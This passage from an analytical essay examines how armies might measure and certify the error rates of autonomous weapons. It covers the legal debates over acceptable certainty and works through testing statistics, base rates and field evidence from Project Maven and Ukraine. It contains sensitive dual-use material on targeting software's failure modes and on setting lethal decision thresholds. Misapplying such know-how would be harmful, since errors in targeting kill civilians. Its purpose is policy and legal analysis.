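Heller argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an ideal soldier who doesn't exist. In Heller's more realistic version of the Human Rights Watch example, the children with toy guns are fifteen-year-old boys. The soldier is a new recruit who is terrified, has not slept for 36 hours and recently saw a friend die, and might well shoot them.

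Heller supports the argument with experiments. American military cadets had to decide quickly whether men were holding guns or harmless objects. They mistook tools for guns more often after seeing pictures of Middle Eastern men in traditional dress. In another study, students holding a gun were more likely than students holding a ball to see guns in other people's hands. Soldiers who had spent 49 minutes on a mentally demanding task were 16 percent more likely to shoot at a target by mistake. Fifty-nine percent of severely sleep-deprived Norwegian cadets were willing to obey an order to shoot at people whom nobody had positively identified as combatants.

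In one experiment directly relevant to the best-trained-crew standard, Navy officers in a simulator judged the threat from approaching aircraft in six 18-minute scenarios. They gave too much weight to evidence that supported their conclusions, and the order in which information arrived strongly affected their judgments. Experienced officers were as biased as trainees. If that is true of other targeting tasks, the best crews may outperform average ones by less than armies assume, though a single air defence simulation is weak evidence.

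Heller concludes from this that autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the law better than soldiers do. The evidence is strong against the idea of an ideal soldier, but it supports this forecast much more weakly, because showing that people make mistakes does not show that a machine makes fewer. Many of the experiments also gave people only a moment to decide about a person with an object in one hand. A drone crew looking at a tank usually has minutes, and the target is larger and more distinctive. The crew's error rate could be much lower than the experiments suggest, although extra time might not help, as Uruzgan shows.

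Bo, a legal researcher, argues in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) that comparing humans with autonomous weapons is misconceived. Armed forces plan to combine people with AI, so the useful question is how well the combination performs. People choose and label the pictures used to train the software, and software increasingly proposes the targets that people approve. A mistake in one part can cause a mistake in another, which makes it hard to tell whose error it was. Removing the soldier therefore doesn't eliminate human bias. If the people who labelled the training pictures tended to mistake trailers for tanks, the drone would have the same tendency in every attack.

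Bo also asks how to compare human and machine errors when there are no adequate statistics on human errors. States don't agree on how much error to accept either. Bo asks whether a weapon would be inherently indiscriminate at a 50 percent error rate or only at 70 percent, and finds no settled answer. Research on medical errors suggests that people tolerate fewer mistakes from AI than from humans, so the public might not accept even a machine that matched the human error rate.

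Bo is right that the statistics are missing, and their absence undermines Heller's forecast as much as the critics' pessimism. But Bo goes too far in concluding that accuracy rates are of limited use as benchmarks. An army can test people, software, and the two combined on the same task. It will eventually have to make that comparison, because when the drone flies beyond radio range, its software chooses the vehicle without anyone's help. The argument about combined systems is a good reason to include the crew with software among the baselines, and to count the people who planned the mission and set the target profile as part of the system under test.

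### Cummings and certification before launch

Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, proposed a way to use such a comparison in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019). Many campaigners demand "meaningful human control" over each attack. Cummings objects that this often means asking a tired or frightened person to decide in seconds, and suggests "meaningful human certification" instead. People would decide in advance which targets to attack and under what conditions, and certify the weapon only after rigorous tests.

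Certification has two layers. At the strategic layer, a senior decision-maker, usually with legal advice, certifies that a target is lawful and states the conditions under which it remains so. At the design layer, engineers and the military have to show that the weapon is more likely than a human to find and attack that target successfully. For a moving or newly discovered target, Cummings would require proof that the weapon is "significantly better than humans in similar circumstances", including at identifying the target, responding to unexpected events and following the rules of engagement.

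Under this test, Cummings accepted weapons such as the Tomahawk cruise missile against buildings, bridges and other fixed objects on good maps. The Tomahawk can fly over a thousand miles and hit within metres by comparing the terrain with stored images, without relying on machine learning. Cummings excluded attacks with high uncertainty for the time being, giving the example of the Black Hawk case, in which there was little time to identify an unexpected moving object. People do badly at this, but Cummings judged the image recognisers of 2019 to be worse, because they failed on ordinary vehicles in unusual positions, such as a school bus lying on its side. Those failures don't show how newer software would perform, but the requirement still applies. The drone in the valley would need to meet it, because the tanks it targets move and nobody has located them individually before launch.

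Heller endorses certification but sets a less strict standard than Cummings, requiring a weapon to perform "at least as well as human soldiers". A weapon that seems to equal human crews in a small trial may be somewhat worse, and Cummings's requirement that it be significantly better allows for that uncertainty. Cummings's standard is safer for a weapon that nobody can call back.

Passing the test could also create a duty to use the weapon. Cummings argues that if machines ever prove superior at attacking moving targets, armies will have an obligation to use them, and CNA similarly suggests that a lower rate of mistaken attacks could make autonomous weapons a feasible precaution under Article 57. If the baseline is set too low, commanders might then feel obliged to choose a bad weapon over a crew that performs better.

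People can still make mistakes when they certify a target. In 1999 an American guided bomb struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. The bomb worked properly, but the CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates for the intended target, a warehouse about 500 yards away. An error rate that counts only mistakes that happen after launch will leave out this kind of mistake for both people and machines.

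### Why the baseline is hard to measure

The CNA data show what share of civilian casualties came from misidentification. Heller cites a higher estimate, 70 percent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq. Neither figure is an error rate, because misidentification could account for half of all civilian casualties even in an army that almost never misidentifies anyone, if that army also causes very little collateral damage.

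Calculating an error rate requires counting the errors, and many probably never enter the records. A unit that kills a farmer it believes to be a fighter may report a dead fighter. In the Kunar case, the soldiers learned the truth because the district police told them an hour later. In another of CNA's cases, a sniper shot a man carrying something out of a ditch, and the mistake was discovered because Afghan police with the snipers recognised him as a local farmer. Early reports can also be wrong. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff first announced that the Iranian airliner had been diving outside its usual corridor, but the later investigation found that it had been climbing within the corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

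American forces in Afghanistan began systematically tracking civilian casualties only in late 2008, seven years into the war, and at first only to answer outside allegations. Lewis and Ilachinski acknowledge that the tracking was far from perfect. Friendly fire is probably easier to count, because an army can identify its own dead. It caused 19 of the 109 US casualties in the main combat phase in Iraq in 2003, including the pilot of a Navy jet that a Patriot missile battery shot down. This figure is again a share of casualties, so it doesn't show how often forces made mistakes.

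Correct decisions to hold fire leave even less trace in the records. The usual measure, as Lewis and Ilachinski define it, is the share of strikes that harmed civilians. It leaves out every civilian whom a soldier looked at and rightly ignored. Suppose a crew sees 50 tanks and 1,000 civilian vehicles in a month, and attacks 45 of the tanks and 5 of the civilian vehicles. Its error rate is 10 percent per strike (5 in 50) but 0.5 percent per civilian vehicle (5 in 1,000). Engineers who test an image recogniser typically report the second kind of figure, while military records contain at best the first. If a machine performed identically to this crew, comparing its 0.5 percent with the crew's 10 percent would make it look twenty times better.

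People and machines also do different jobs, so a raw comparison of their rates of civilian harm would mostly reflect differences between their missions. CNA recommends trying autonomous weapons first where civilians are rare or easy to recognise, such as under water and in air defence. That is sensible, but it means the first autonomous weapons will build up good records on easy missions while infantry go on making decisions in towns. Lewis and Ilachinski warn that even a single force's rate of civilian harm varies with the terrain, the type of operation and whether the enemy deliberately puts civilians at risk.

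War records alone therefore can't supply a baseline for the drone in the valley. The army would have to create one by showing the same recorded scenes, from the same camera and heat sensor, to the drone's software, to crews working alone and to crews using the software. The scenes would need to include many civilian vehicles as well as tanks, and the organisers would need to know what each vehicle was. The crews should be those who would otherwise fly the mission, working under normal procedures at both the start and the end of a normal shift. The trial can't reproduce the fear of being attacked, but that matters less for drone crews, who often work at a distance from the fighting, than for infantry.

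## Measure the error rate and decide what is low enough

In a trial like that, the software either flags a vehicle as a target or leaves it alone, and the results give three measures. The miss rate is the share of real targets that the software fails to flag. The false positive rate is the share of non-targets that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged objects that are targets. A commander deciding whether to launch mostly needs to know precision, because it is the chance that the next vehicle the drone dives on is a tank.

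Raising the cut-off, the minimum match score at which the drone attacks, lowers the false positive rate but raises the miss rate. Either rate can look excellent by itself, since a drone that never attacks has no false positives even though it misses every tank.

Match scores usually run from 0 to 1, but a score of 0.99 doesn't mean the software is right 99 times in 100. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, describes a 2015 experiment in which image recognisers labelled patterns resembling static or wavy lines as animals and other objects, with more than 99.6 percent confidence. Newer software may not fail on those patterns, but an army still has to test how often matches with a given score are correct.

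### The same software in two valleys

Suppose a classifier catches 95 percent of targets and wrongly flags 2 percent of non-targets. In one valley it examines 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are tanks. In another, during a large armoured attack, 900 of the 1,000 vehicles it examines are tanks.

| | 20 tanks in 1,000 vehicles | 900 tanks in 1,000 vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks flagged | 19 | 855 |
| Tanks missed | 1 | 45 |
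| Other vehicles flagged | about 20 | 2 |
| Precision | 49% | 99.8% |

The software is identical in both valleys, yet in the first about half the vehicles it flags are not targets, and in the second almost all of them are. The difference comes from the base rate, the share of targets among everything the software examines. If *s* is the share of targets it catches, *f* the false positive rate and *b* the base rate, then

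precision = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

To reach 99 percent precision in the first valley, the classifier would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 5,000, a hundredth of its current rate.

If the loitering drone specified earlier meets one civilian vehicle every two hours, it will meet one in every eight fifteen-minute flights on average. With a 2 percent false positive rate, it would wrongly flag a civilian vehicle about once in 400 flights. It would make roughly 190 correct attacks for each wrong one if half its flights find a tank, but only about four if one flight in a hundred does. Precision therefore depends as much on the army knowing where the tanks are as on the software. It also depends on flight time, since a drone flying for four hours would wrongly flag a civilian vehicle about once in 25 flights.

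These sums are correct only if the 2 percent applies to each vehicle. If engineers measured it per picture, the risk could be much higher, because the drone takes many pictures of the same lorry. In the worst case, where errors in successive pictures are independent and a single match triggers an attack, thirty pictures would give the lorry a 45 percent chance of being hit. Anyone reading a test report therefore needs to check whether the error rate is per vehicle or per picture.

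### An average can hide a school bus

A single false positive rate also averages over very different objects. In the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), the law professor Charles Trumbull imagines a drone that correctly identifies armoured vehicles 99 percent of the time but mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle.

The overall false positive rate could easily hide a high error rate for one type of vehicle. Suppose that one civilian vehicle in 200 is a school bus, and that the drone wrongly flags 10 percent of school buses but only 0.1 percent of other civilian vehicles. Its false positive rate for all civilian vehicles is then about 0.15 percent, which looks very good even though about a third of the false positives are school buses.

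Trumbull considers the risk unacceptable at first sight, because destroying one armoured vehicle is only a modest advantage, but argues that commanders can reduce the risk by how they use the drone. They could fly it at night, when buses are usually empty and parked at schools, and program it to stay 500 feet away from every school. These precautions are sensible for a fault that testers have already found, but they don't protect against a similar fault with another vehicle, such as an ambulance, that nobody thought to test.

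### How many tests a claim needs

Suppose the drone makes no errors in its trials. If its true error rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without an error is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For an error rate of 1 percent, this chance drops below 5 percent at 299 trials. An army that sees 299 error-free trials can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below 1 percent. To show with the same confidence that it is below 0.1 percent, the army needs 2,995 error-free trials. The upper limit on the error rate is approximately three divided by the number of error-free trials.

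If the system makes one error, the army needs 473 trials to support the same claim that the error rate is below 1 percent. The army should also fix the number of trials in advance, since otherwise it could keep testing until the results looked good enough by chance.

A small test can also reject a good weapon. A drone with a true error rate of 0.5 percent, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 percent chance of completing 299 trials without an error. To avoid rejecting such drones, an army has to run more trials and allow a few errors.

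Comparing the drone with people takes far more. Suppose human crews wrongly attack 2 percent of the civilian vehicles they see and the drone 1 percent. The standard formula for the number of trials in each group is

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one. With error rates of 1 and 2 percent, the army needs about 2,300 trials for the drone and another 2,300 for the crews. With only 300 of each, the expected result would be three errors against six, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The army needs somewhat fewer trials if the crews and the software judge the same scenes and tend to make errors on the same ones. Even so, checking Cummings's requirement that a weapon be significantly better than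 humans takes a lot of testing.

All of these numbers assume independent trials of the right kind. To measure how often the software attacks civilians, every trial has to include a non-target, so showing it 299 tanks gives no information about that rate. If the army tests the software on 300 pictures of ten lorries, and it gets either all the pictures of a given lorry right or all of them wrong, the army has run only ten trials, and a perfect score is compatible with an error rate as high as 26 percent.

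Random sampling also tends to miss rare objects. In the school bus example, 299 civilian vehicles chosen at random would include one or two buses on average, and the trial would have an 86 percent chance of recording no error on a bus. Testing 29 different buses would give a 95 percent chance of exposing the fault. To show that the error rate for buses is below 1 percent, the army would have to test 299 buses without an error.

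The army has to repeat all this for each set of conditions, and perhaps for each software update. Engineers can simulate some of the scenes, but the claim then depends on how closely the simulated scenes resemble the valley.

### When every drone makes the same mistake

An error rate gives the average number of mistakes but not how they cluster. An army that makes 1,000 attacks with an error rate of 1 percent should expect about ten mistakes. If the errors are independent, as when each depends on a chance combination of light and angle, the number will almost always fall between four and sixteen. But the drones might all share a fault triggered by some condition, such as a new kind of camouflage net on civilian lorries, that has a 1 percent chance of being present. In the extreme case, there is a 99 percent chance that no attack goes wrong and a 1 percent chance that all 1,000 do, which still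 averages ten mistakes.

The same average can therefore describe either a small, steady number of accidents or a 1 percent chance of a massacre. We could not tell these apart from a trial on an ordinary day, because in the second case every drone would pass. For this kind of fault, testing 299 drones under the same conditions counts as a single trial.

Scharre argues that machine errors differ from human ones mainly in that copies of a weapon carry the same software, so a flaw in one is probably present in all. People vary more, and thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake. Scharre gives an example from ordinary aviation software. Eight American F-22 fighters were crossing the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific when all their onboard computer systems shut down. Testing had not revealed how the software would react to the date line,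 even though everyone knew it was there.

People do share some faults. Any crew that received the CIA's coordinates in 1999 would have bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and a mistaken intelligence report can mislead a whole brigade. Such faults also affect autonomous weapons, because people give them their areas and target profiles, and their software adds another source of shared error.

The harm from a shared fault depends on how many attacks take place before somebody notices it. Scharre calls this the weapon's damage potential and compares four weapons that attack radars using the same flawed seeker. A HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that its crew has chosen, and the crew can stop firing after one bad result. A Harpy searches for more than two and a half hours, which gives it more chances to find a wrong target, though it can hit only one. A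 reusable drone that asks for permission before each shot exposes its flaw one target at a time, while one that needs no permission could keep firing until it ran out of missiles. The army also has to add up the damage from all the weapons of the same type in the air at once.

This suggests launching a few drones and checking the results before sending more, which limits the harm from a shared fault even if nobody knows what the fault is. Launching in stages also gives up much of the advantage of a large swarm. An army could instead load different recognition software into different drones, but it would have to test each version separately, and versions trained on the same pictures may still share the fault.

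### A threshold for a single attack

Suppose the drone has flagged a vehicle, and the probability that it is a valid target is *p*. Let *V* be the value of a correct attack and *C* the cost of a wrongful one, both compared with holding fire. Attacking has a positive expected value if

*pV* − (1 − *p*)*C* > 0,

which means that the drone should attack only if

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *V*).

If a wrongful attack is as bad as a correct one is good, the threshold is 50 percent. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold rises to 90 percent, and if it is 99 times as bad, to 99 percent.

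The *p* in this formula is the precision in that valley. The classifier with the 95 and 2 percent rates meets a 99 percent threshold only where at least 68 of every 100 vehicles it examines are targets. An army with a fixed standard of certainty would therefore have to keep the drone out of most places where civilians drive, or raise the classifier's cut-off and accept more missed targets.

The military lawyers Schmitt and Schauss (2019) propose a very similar test in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*. They argue that an attack is lawful when the value of its intended effect, multiplied by the probability of achieving it, exceeds the value of the unintended harm, multiplied by the probability of that harm. They include both the chance that the weapon destroys what it hits and the chance that destroying it achieves the commander's purpose. If both chances are 100 percent, their formula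 reduces to the threshold above. If destroying the tank has only a 50 percent chance of achieving that purpose, *V* falls by half, and a threshold of 90 percent rises to about 95 percent.

On this view, the more valuable the target, the more doubt an attacker may accept. Schmitt and Schauss contrast an attack that would disrupt the enemy's command during a battle with one on a low-level fighter. They also warn against applying the formula mechanically, because nobody can calculate exactly how valuable an attack is or how likely it is to succeed.

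A commander can follow that advice and use the formula as a way of thinking, but a drone's software needs a numerical cut-off. An army that uses autonomous weapons therefore has to settle in advance, and in numbers, a judgment that lawyers have deliberately left open. Whoever sets the cut-off at 90 percent certainty has accepted, perhaps without noticing, that hitting a civilian vehicle is nine times as bad as hitting a tank is good. At 97 percent, the ratio is about 32.

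### Why many lawyers and philosophers reject the trade

The simple threshold has no minimum. If the benefit of hitting a real target is four times the harm of a wrongful attack, the threshold is 20 percent, and the formula permits an attack on somebody who is 80 percent likely to be a civilian. This is hard to reconcile with Article 50's rule on doubt or Article 52's similar presumption about houses, schools and other normally civilian objects.

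The formula also confuses two legal questions. Proportionality allows an attacker to weigh civilian harm against military advantage, but only when attacking a military objective. The formula uses the same kind of weighing to decide whether something may be treated as a military objective, so a sufficiently valuable suspect loses protection that an unimportant one would keep.

Schmitt and Schauss reply that their approach describes the law better than a fixed threshold does. Diplomats debated the rule on doubt in the 1970s, rejected amendments that would have changed it, and never settled how much doubt is too much. States have since accepted that attackers may act with some doubt. Schmitt and Schauss hold that merely speculative evidence can't justify an attack, but they decline to say how much stronger the evidence must be.

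Sari finds that states describe the required certainty differently. Britain gives a person the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is "substantial". Norway requires that the person or object be more likely than not a lawful target. France and Spain require "reasonable certainty", and the United States requires a good-faith belief based on more than speculation. Only Norway's wording converts directly into a number, a probability above 50 percent. Sari agrees with Schmitt and Schauss that the necessary certainty varies with the military advantage and the danger of a mistake, and considers the search for one fixed threshold misconceived.

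The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is much stricter about autonomous weapons. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) requires commanders to ensure that "any and all possible strikes" will be lawful, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active. A low average error rate is not enough to meet this standard, because 99 lawful attacks cannot compensate for an unlawful one. In practice, the standard is similar to the ICRC's proposal to confine such weapons to situations without civilians, where a false positive would not harm a civilian.

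Read literally, the requirement would rule out nearly every weapon, since any weapon can hit the wrong thing, and, as Trumbull points out, the law does not hold attackers strictly liable for all civilian harm. A more workable reading is that each strike the commander can foresee has to be reasonable on its own merits. If a drone mistakes one school bus in ten for a target, this reading still rules out sending it down a road where school buses run, however low its average error rate.

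Haque (2012), in *Killing in the Fog of War*, argues that balancing ignores the moral differences between killing and letting die and between killing civilians intentionally and unintentionally. Shooting an innocent person by mistake is worse than sparing a fighter who later kills one, so the two errors can't simply offset each other. Haque also argues that, in a wide range of cases, balancing would let soldiers intentionally kill people who are probably, or even almost certainly, civilians.

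Haque instead proposes a minimum standard, under which soldiers may not intentionally kill anyone without a reasonable belief that the person is a combatant, whatever the advantage. Above that minimum, the required certainty depends on the stakes. In an example that Schmitt and Schauss summarise, a soldier sees three armed men. If they threaten nobody right now, the soldier must be reasonably convinced that they are insurgents before attacking. Reasonable confidence is enough if they seem about to attack a similar number of people, and reasonable belief is enough if they threaten many more. Soldiers must also accept some personal risk to reach the necessary certainty, and must hold their fire if they can't reach it or won't take the risk.

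*Deontological Distinction in War* (2019), a reply to Haque, keeps a minimum standard but requires that most of the evidence indicate the target is a combatant, partly because relying on beliefs raises conceptual and practical problems. This standard suits machines, which can weigh evidence whether or not they believe anything. The paper also rejects Haque's extra weighting above the minimum as double-counting.

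An army could program the drone to attack only when *p* exceeds both the floor and *C*/(*C* + *V*), so that a very valuable target could not justify an attack on a probable civilian. This would not satisfy anyone who thinks "more likely than not" is far too low a standard for a weapon that can wait. A soldier under fire may have a second to decide, but a drone that is not under fire can usually circle again, and if the vehicle was a tank and gets away, the army may find it the next day. Haque's demand that soldiers take risks to gain certainty applies more strongly to a machine, because the army risks only the machine.

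### Numbers that armed forces have published

Militaries sometimes publish numerical limits for weapons. The clearest example is for cluster munitions, which scatter many small bomblets, some of which fail to explode and later kill civilians. In 2008 the US Defense Department ruled that any cluster munition used after 2018 must leave less than 1 percent of its bomblets unexploded. The requirement was "unwaiverable", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Reversing Course, DoD Will Retain Cluster Munitions*.

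The 1 percent standard never took effect. In November 2017 the US Department of Defense decided to keep its existing stocks until it had better replacements. The Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2019) says that commanders may now use munitions that miss the standard in extreme situations, to meet immediate needs in war. Outsiders could see that the policy had changed because the standard had been published, but publishing it didn't prevent the change.

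No armed force appears to have published a comparable limit for target identification, such as a maximum false positive rate. Directive 3000.09 aims to minimise the probability and consequences of failures that lead to unintended attacks, but it does not state how low the probability must be. American rules of engagement in Afghanistan and Iraq required "reasonable certainty" about a target, and a 2013 policy on counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields required "near certainty", but neither standard included a percentage. Classified requirements may well contain figures.

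This silence is understandable. A false positive rate is harder to define than a dud rate because it applies only to one set of conditions, while a bomblet has either exploded or not. An enemy could also exploit detailed figures. But an army could publish the form of its requirement without revealing the weapon's weaknesses. For the drone in the valley, the army might require tests to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the drone makes no more than one wrong attack in 1,000 flights under the stated conditions. It might also set separate limits for buses and ambulances. If each flight counts as one trial, demonstrating the overall limit would take 2,995 flights without a wrong attack.

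## Test the system in battlefield conditions

Those 2,995 flights support the claim only if they resemble the army's wartime flights. Clean tanks parked in the open on a sunny test range are the easiest targets to arrange, but a perfect score against them would be little evidence of how the system would perform in the valley. Armed forces therefore test weapons in stages, from cheap, artificial trials to expensive, realistic ones. Directive 3000.09 requires American autonomous weapons to work as expected in realistic conditions, against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures.

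### From simulation to the field

Testing starts with simulation. Engineers run the drone's software on recorded and computer-generated scenes, where they can show it the same tank from hundreds of angles or put a school bus on the road as often as they like. This finds many faults cheaply and endangers nobody. But engineers can only simulate conditions they have thought of, and simulated images may lack the dust, blur and glare of real ones. Before counting simulated flights as evidence, the army should film some of the same scenes in the field and check that the software makes the same mistakes in both.

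Range trials fly the actual drone, with a dummy warhead, over tanks, wrecks and civilian vehicles. They expose faults that appear only in the complete aircraft, such as a camera that shakes or a processor that overheats. For the drone in the valley, the range crew would also create every condition in which it should abort, using mannequins for people. The crew should record which object the drone chose separately from whether it hit that object, because a drone that dives on a bus and misses has still failed at choosing a target, which is the more important half of the test.

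In operational tests, ordinary crews operate the drone instead of the manufacturer's engineers. An opposing team can hide its tanks, deploy decoys, jam signals and change its methods after watching the drone. More flights give a better estimate of the error rate against a passive target, because that rate is roughly fixed, but when the opponent learns, the first week's results may no longer hold in the third. The army therefore also has to measure how fast performance falls and how long the engineers need to restore it.

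Restoring it usually means changing the software, and then the army has to test again. Repeating the old scenes shows whether the new version has broken something that used to work. But the engineers may have tuned the software to those scenes, so the army also needs scenes the engineers have never seen. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study based on dozens of interviews, describes a Ukrainian defence ministry team that keeps a validation set that does not overlap with its training pictures. If a model has learned to recognise a particular tank, the set shows that tank in other colours, in camouflage, hidden in bushes and under an anti-drone net.

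It is hard to repeat the tests after every software update during a war. CSIS also describes a Ukrainian network of microphones that detects incoming drones and missiles. When a new type appears, the developers need about a week to collect enough recordings, and then they update every sensor remotely. That speed suits a warning system, but an autonomous weapon would need more testing than a week allows. At 100 test flights a day, an army would need a month to repeat the 2,995 flights. If it updated the weapon every week, it would replace the software about four times in that month. It would have to test most updates in simulation, or update less often and fall behind the enemy.

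### Why a laboratory score does not carry over

In 2021 the US Air Force described a test in which a small change in conditions made an experimental targeting program much less accurate. According to Defense One's report, *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program had performed well when it looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. Testers then gave it data from a different sensor and had it look for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Major General Daniel Simpson said the program was then right perhaps 25 percent of the time, although it estimated its accuracy at 90 percent.

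The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so it is impossible to tell from this account which change caused the problem. Simpson blamed the training data and did not think the Air Force should give up on such software. Cummings, whom Defense One also cited, explained that software becomes brittle when it learns from too many pictures taken from one vantage point. Armed forces often have this problem because pictures of an enemy's missiles are much harder to collect than pictures of pedestrians.

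The false confidence is more worrying than the low score. Suppose an army had set this program's confidence cut-off at 90 percent because it considered a wrongful attack nine times as bad as a correct one was good. If only a quarter of the attacks were correct, the average attack would do net harm equal to the good done by six and a half correct ones. Raising the cut-off slightly would not have helped much, since the program also gave its mistakes high confidence scores. The test is five years old and can't show how well current software performs, but it shows why testers should recheck a program's confidence against its results whenever conditions change.

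The pictures can change as the war changes. In 2022 the Ukrainian ministry's team trained its first models on footage from fixed cameras along main roads, where Russian columns were driving. After the Russians retreated from the north, there were few columns left to film. The models were still as good at recognizing vehicles in road-camera footage, but the team had to start again with drone footage, in which vehicles appeared at different sizes and angles.

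Bad weather affects the camera images that the software relies on. The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* describes a trial in which light rain blurred the lens of a cheap attack drone and sent it off course for about 20 minutes. It then recovered and found its practice target, a civilian car. The drone in the valley, with its fifteen-minute limit, should have aborted by then. If testers recorded only whether the drone reached the car, they would count this flight as a success.

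Camouflage and decoys are harder to test because people keep changing them. CSIS found that AI can detect some decoys and camouflaged vehicles that fool the human eye, but it also listed both among the main obstacles to automatic target recognition. Ihor Matviyuk, whose company Aero Center makes drones for the Ukrainian army, told Air Force Times in March 2026 that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. Matviyuk thinks it works better in large offensives, when vehicles are in the open. His estimate covers missed targets and doesn't measure how often the software picks the wrong thing.

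Wreckage can also attract a drone. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes footage of a Russian Lancet-3 that locked onto an armoured vehicle, turned away at the last moment and struck a pile of debris. A heat sensor can help, and one American reconnaissance drone in Ukraine has a thermal camera good enough to show whether a vehicle was running recently. But a tank hit ten minutes ago is also hot. Tests of the drone in the valley should therefore include both freshly burnt and cold wrecks.

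Jamming can cut off a drone's satellite navigation and the operator's recall order, but it does not stop software on the drone from recognising a tank. The drone may then continue to identify tanks without detecting that it has left the permitted area. A jamming trial should check both that the drone can still find a target and that it aborts when it loses its position.

Some faults will get through all these tests. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* reports on a study of this problem by Arthur Holland Michel for the UN's disarmament research institute. If testing shows that a camera confuses trees with people, soldiers can watch for that mistake, but they may not learn of a fault that testing missed until after the shooting. Nobody will be watching an autonomous drone's camera feed, so knowing about a fault helps only if the commander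 can keep the drone away from whatever confuses it.

### Project Maven against soldiers

Project Maven is the Pentagon's programme for using AI to find targets in satellite and drone images. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 exercise in North Carolina in which the software scanned satellite images and proposed a decommissioned tank as a target. Soldiers agreed with the software, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. The exercise tested whether the software could recognise a tank, but not whether a disabled one was worth attacking.

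The best-known figures come from a 2024 Bloomberg report, which the Kyiv Independent summarises in *Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*. Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time. Maven did so about 60 percent of the time, and 30 percent in snow. Air Force Times says the figures cover objects in general, and puts Maven's rate below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility.

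An army needs this kind of comparison, in which people and software do the same job, but the published figures leave out important parts. They give no score for the soldiers in snow, so we can't tell whether Maven falls further behind them in bad weather or whether snow makes the job nearly as hard for them. The figures also don't show how often the software or the soldiers mistook something else for a tank, which matters more for civilians than how often they missed one.

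The figures are also old. Air Force Times still relied on them in March 2026, although by then the Pentagon had made Maven an official programme and the system included Anthropic's Claude. A newer version may do much better, but outsiders cannot check without new figures.

### Hitting the object that a pilot chose

The war in Ukraine provides far more experience than any test range, mostly of the last moments of an attack. Both sides use large numbers of first-person-view drones, which pilots steer by video from an onboard camera. Jamming often cuts the link to the pilot as the drone approaches the target. With "last-mile targeting", the pilot selects an object on the screen while the link still works, and the drone keeps flying towards it after the link fails. *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* (Litnarovych, 2026) describes this phase as the final several hundred metres.

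A drone used this way is semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definitions, because a person selected the target. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) treats last-mile targeting separately from weapons that run a whole engagement by themselves, and argues that criticism of one type of military AI often doesn't apply to another. Good results for one type often don't apply to another either.

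CSIS reports that last-mile guidance raises the share of drones that reach their targets from about 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent, and that units need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These figures are consistent, since a 10–20 percent success rate implies five to ten launches per hit and a 70–80 percent rate implies fewer than two. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company The Fourth Law makes guidance modules, told The Kyiv Independent that one brigade's success rate rose from 20 to 80 percent, but he called the results preliminary.

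These figures come from the people who make and use the drones, not from a controlled trial, and units may well have used guided and ordinary drones on different missions. CSIS also notes that Ukrainian forces expect a hit within a "reasonable radius", not on a particular point of the target. Even a gain half as large would explain why the army wants guided drones.

Other accounts from the same period are less favourable. A Ukrainian manufacturer quoted by the Institute for the Study of War said in May 2025 that the technology was still "raw", that drones had trouble following moving targets, and that the cameras on first-person-view drones could not recognise targets at 500 metres. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* also reported that AI drones could not yet hit moving trucks. Yet CSIS gives an average recognition range of one kilometre in combat, and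 describes a module from ZIR that can reportedly hit vehicles moving at 64 kilometres an hour. The difference is probably due partly to the cameras and partly to commercial interest, since the favourable figures often come from companies selling modules. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told The Kyiv Independent that marketing seemed to drive much of the talk about AI in Ukrainian drones.

Ukraine has quickly expanded its use of these drones. It bought about 10,000 AI-guided drones in 2024, roughly 0.5 percent of its drone production. Bondar estimated that the army wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have such guidance (Breaking Defense, 2025).

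A high hit rate does not show that drones are hitting the right targets. Suppose pilots launch 1,000 drones and choose the wrong object 2 percent of the time. If 15 percent of the drones hit what the pilot chose, they destroy 147 real targets and 3 wrong ones. If guidance raises the hit rate to 75 percent, they destroy 735 real targets and 15 wrong ones. In both cases, 2 percent of the hits are on wrong targets. With guidance, the army therefore makes five times as many mistakes if it launches all 1,000 drones, but about the same number as before if it stops after destroying 147 real targets.

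Last-mile guidance creates one new risk. A drone that used to crash when its link failed now completes the attack, even if a civilian has arrived. The drone usually flies without its link for only a short time. At 100 kilometres an hour, it covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds, and the three kilometres over which ZIR's module can reportedly work alone in 108 seconds. With one civilian vehicle every two hours, as in the valley, the chance that one arrives in those 108 seconds is about 1.5 percent, so the comparison with artillery shells holds.

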